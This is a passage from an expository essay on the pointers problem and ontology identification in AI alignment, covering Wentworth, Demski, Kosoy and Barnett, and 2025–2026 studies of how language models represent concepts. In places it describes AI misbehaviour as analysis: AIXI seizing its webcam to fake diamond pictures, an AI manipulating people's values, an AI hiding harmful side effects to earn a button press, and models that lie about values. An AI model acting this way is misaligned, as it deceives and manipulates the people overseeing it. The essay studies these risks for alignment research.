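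*Bargaining* doesn't require a common model. Suppose Ana and Bo can pay each other in units of utility. If Bo needs Ana's consent to build the dam, he will offer at most 3, but she will want at least 6, so he won't build it. If he doesn't need her consent, she will pay up to 6 to stop him, and he will accept anything over 3. The river stays undammed in both cases, but in the second Ana has to pay, and if she were too poor to do so, Bo would build the dam.

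Critch's rule describes the efficient bargains. It suits Ana and Bo because they need to share only the machine's possible actions, its observations and the number of steps. Bo doesn't have to supply a probability for the spirit. With equal weights, the dam scores −6 + 3 = −3, so the machine doesn't build it.

Suppose the machine watches the river for a season before it decides, and nothing it sees changes Ana's belief in the spirit. It will build the dam if Bo's beliefs gave the season's observations more than twice the probability that Ana's did. If the spirit affects nothing the machine can observe, the weights can shift only because Ana and Bo disagree about other things, such as how much rain to expect, so Ana could lose the river because Bo was better at predicting the weather.

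## What does this view add to ontology identification?

An AI's model may have no variable for diamonds, just as Bo's model had none for Ana's river spirit. Researchers were studying this diamond problem, also called ontology identification, years before Wentworth wrote about human values. Physics can define a diamond but not Joan's happiness, so comparing the diamond problem with the problem of human values shows which difficulties come from the AI's model and which come from the person's.

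### Finding diamonds in a learned model

The tutorial on *ontology identification* gives AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, Yudkowsky's goal of making as much diamond as possible. AIXI considers every computer program that could predict its sensory inputs from its actions, and relies most on those that have predicted well. If AIXI has a webcam, we know that each program's output is a prediction of the webcam's signal, but we don't know what anything inside the program means. Even if a program contained a perfect model of every atom on Earth, we would have no general rule for finding the diamonds in it. We could only ask AIXI for pictures of diamonds, which it could get by taking control of the webcam, without making any diamonds.

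Suppose we allow only programs that simulate a universe of simple, indivisible atoms. We then know where the carbon is and can tell the agent to count it. But the real universe follows quantum physics, so none of these programs describes it directly. The simplest one that fits the agent's observations would contain a huge computer, built of simple atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls the webcam. The agent would try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe around this computer and would ignore real diamonds.

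Even an agent that sensibly redefined carbon in terms of nuclei would have to decide whether to care about carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. The agent can't get the answer from physics. The tutorial compares this to asking whether chimpanzees are people. Once we know that minds have parts, we have to decide how much we care about a mind with only some of them.

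These questions would probably come up well before any new discovery in physics. A real AI can't track every atom, so it would think about wings when designing an aeroplane and atoms when doing chemistry. It could switch to a more efficient way of representing diamonds at any time.

### What changes when the goal is a person's

| | Diamonds | Joan's happiness or Edith's ghost |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the goal stated? | In a definition the designers wrote | In the world model of Ruth or Edith |
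| Does its object exist? | Yes | Perhaps not |
| Can the designers revise its terms? | Yes | No |
| Can anyone check the result? | Yes | Perhaps never |

Nobody can read the AI's world model in the diamond problem, and in Ruth's case nobody can read hers either. According to *The Pointers Problem*, the AI and its designers see only a person's behavior and perhaps the physical workings of their brain. The person's own introspection is incomplete and sometimes wrong. Wentworth compares an AI that has no notion of a person's variables to one that has to imitate a text-search program without access to text.

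Carbon-14 is a borderline case of carbon, but carbon has plenty of clear cases. Edith's ghost may have no clear cases from which to extend the concept.

Programmers who learn nuclear physics can rewrite their definition of diamond, but they can't rewrite Edith's world model. The AI could teach her about the pipes, but doing so might change the values it was meant to serve. In his commentary on *The Pointers Problem*, Demski warns that an AI that is uncertain about people's values has an incentive to manipulate people into holding values that are easier to satisfy. The diamond problem avoids this risk because the definition of diamond doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind.

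A jeweller can test a stone, but in Wentworth's example, he might want a person who went missing ten years ago to have a happy life even if he never finds out whether they did. He came to this idea partly by studying how companies reward staff, which is hard when nobody can tell, even afterwards, who made a mistake. Designers have the same trouble rewarding an AI for an outcome nobody can recognize.

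The two problems are still closely related. The tutorial uses diamonds to isolate one difficulty, and argues that anyone who can't solve it for diamonds probably can't solve it for more complicated values. It also suggests that people who see no room for love in a universe of atoms have the same problem, because they can't find what they value in the new picture. The tutorial's requirement is stricter than Wentworth's in one respect, since the goal must survive every future change in the AI's model, while Wentworth's definition covers only how one given model corresponds to another.

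### How new is the problem?

In her review of Wentworth's post, Kosoy called the question important but not that novel. She thought it very similar to de Blanc's problem of ontological crises, in which a single agent translates its goal from an old model into a new one, and pointed out that Wentworth himself cites Demski. She wrote that causal diagrams might be a better way to approach the question, but that the post did little to show this.

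Demski was more impressed. He thought Wentworth had found a new and better way to state the problem, as a direct conflict between valuing variables in our own models and valuing how things actually are. Demski added that this was close to some of Yudkowsky's earlier writing. His commentary also separates the mismatch between ontologies, which he took to be Wentworth's main subject, from four problems that people confuse with it:

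- People lack the computing power to evaluate options fully by their own values.
- Designers can't hand over human values whole, so they need a short instruction that leads an AI to learn them.
- A person's behaviour fits many different sets of values.
- An AI that is still learning people's values has an incentive to manipulate them.

Kosoy seems right about the mathematics, since de Blanc proposed a method of translation and Wentworth's post contains none. But the change from one agent to two matters more than her review suggests. De Blanc's agent knows both of its models and has given up the old one, so it can search for the best map between them and has no reason to consult its former beliefs. Ruth still holds her beliefs, and the AI has to infer them. Proposals that the AI defer to her judgement of its accuracy, or start from her prior, make sense only because her beliefs still count.

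### The alien who understands happiness

One reader of Wentworth's post argued that it combines two problems. Suppose you meet an alien and talk about happiness until you agree on what the word refers to, but the alien doesn't care whether people are happy. If this is a pointers problem, it is very different from the one posed by a child who believes in ghosts. The reader suggested using "pointers problem" for finding the corresponding variables and "motivation problem" for making an agent care about them.

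Wentworth replied that even if an AI has a variable for what we mean, we may not be able to identify that variable. He imagined training an AI to maximize how often he pushes a button, and promising to push it if the AI gave him a design for a fusion power generator. The AI might know exactly what he wanted and still give him a design with side effects that he wouldn't notice until after he pushed the button.

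The reader objected that this makes a pointer depend on the agent. A sentence would be enough for an alien that obeyed any command it understood, but another alien might need training with rewards, and another might need brain surgery by someone who knew which neurons to alter. Wentworth answered that in each case we have to make sure that the sentence, the rewards or the neurons pick out what we want and nothing else. In his view, the pointers problem is to specify what we mean well enough that someone could use the specification, assuming they can get an AI to follow it.

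On this answer, the alien's indifference isn't part of the pointers problem, so Wentworth and the reader disagree less than they seem to, though they still disagree about how exact the specification has to be. Another reader asked whether the human reward system specifies people's values that precisely when it instils them. Wentworth replied that designers would still need to know which values they were aiming for. The reward system probably isn't that precise, and if Byrnes is right that people's motivation lies outside their world model, people too can understand something without caring about it.

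### Do language models already have the concepts?

After OpenAI released the language model GPT-4, Barnett (2023) argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that one part of alignment had turned out to be easier than some researchers had expected. He separated understanding human values from stating them in a usable form, and both from caring about them. An AI that understood human values might still lie about them or stay silent. Barnett argued that GPT-4 would usually say which outcomes were good, nearly as reliably as an average person, and that it generally did what people intended instead of what they literally said. He expected that people would soon be able to ask a model about an outcome and use its answers as an adequate "human value function".

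Barnett thought this counted against earlier warnings from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work. In a 2017 talk, Soares discussed the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this pretty realistic for a fictional depiction of AI. Barnett didn't expect near-future AI systems to fail so badly at such tasks, though he never claimed that GPT-4 cared about human values.

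Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting human judgements. The difficulty, he said, was getting something so complicated into its preferences, and better prediction didn't solve that problem. Barnett objected that he had explicitly rejected the claim Yudkowsky was answering. Soares came closer to the real disagreement when he said that the hard part of specifying values is singling out what is worth pursuing with enormous power, and that answering ethical dilemmas as well as a person does isn't enough for this. Another commenter pointed out that a better world model makes every goal easier to specify, including bad ones, so what matters is whether good goals become easier to specify relative to the rest.

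A further difficulty for the pointers problem is that a language model judges descriptions. If someone tells it that Joan is miserable and Ruth is sure Joan is happy, it will probably say that this is bad, as Ruth would. But its verdict would be wrong if the description left out Joan's misery and mentioned only her cheerful voice. The AI that monitored Frank had to produce a description of his contentment from his watch and kettle data, and judging descriptions well doesn't help with that.

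Later experiments support part of Barnett's argument. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, asked 21 models to rate nouns on 14 dimensions, such as emotion and morality. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.76, compared with an estimated ceiling of 0.89 for people, and larger models did better. The researchers also asked the models what abstract words such as "justice" brought to mind, and sorted the answers by type. On this task, no model's correlation with people exceeded 0.37, compared with a ceiling above 0.9, and larger models weren't reliably better. The models gave more word associations than people did and fewer emotions and inner states. They can apparently use human categories when a question supplies them, but don't use them as people do when it doesn't. This is only weak evidence about how the models would act, because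 listing associations is very different from making plans.

Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, examined the internal representations of 23 models. In 18, the average representations of typical caring and typical harmful actions pointed in similar directions rather than opposite ones. The researchers then trained four models on 251,334 human moral judgements. Standard training on preferred answers made the models' moral judgements much more accurate but left their internal categories almost unchanged. It also made them easier to trick, raising the success rate of attacks on the smallest model from 26% to 38% on one benchmark. Training that directly reshaped the internal categories changed the model's answers less but cut the rate to 15%. About a fifth of that improvement also appeared when the researchers shuffled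 the judgements at random, so human-like categories can't explain all of it.

Good answers are therefore limited evidence that a model shares a person's concept. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that exams written for people are valid tests of a language model only if the model misunderstands concepts in the ways that people do.

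Perhaps an AI doesn't need human-like concepts. Joe Carlsmith points out in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that image models can be reliable enough to use even though they make mistakes no person would make. He thinks AIs with alien motivations might be similar, but that depending on this would be extremely dangerous with AIs smarter than people. Barnett is still arguing with Yudkowsky and Soares, and in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) he, Erdil and Besiroglu complain that their critics have no standard argument to respond to.

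### What a better model could settle

As of 2026, Barnett looks largely right that models can answer questions about human values. The remaining disagreement is about what happens when an AI acts on those answers, and it is mostly about how to build systems. Researchers can test whether a model's judgements stay reliable when another system searches for plans that score well, and whether it is better to train a model's answers or its internal categories. They can also test methods for making an AI act on a concept it already has, which the indifferent alien does not do.

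Other disagreements are about the concept, and a more capable model wouldn't resolve them. One is whether the alien's indifference belongs to the pointers problem, which is partly a question of what to call it. A more substantial one is what makes a translation correct. Language models already have the concept of a ghost, and one might predict everything Edith would say about hers. It would then have a variable for the ghost's contentment, which the AI in Wentworth's dilemma lacked. But if the ghost doesn't exist, that variable describes only what Edith believes, and she wanted the ghost itself to be content.
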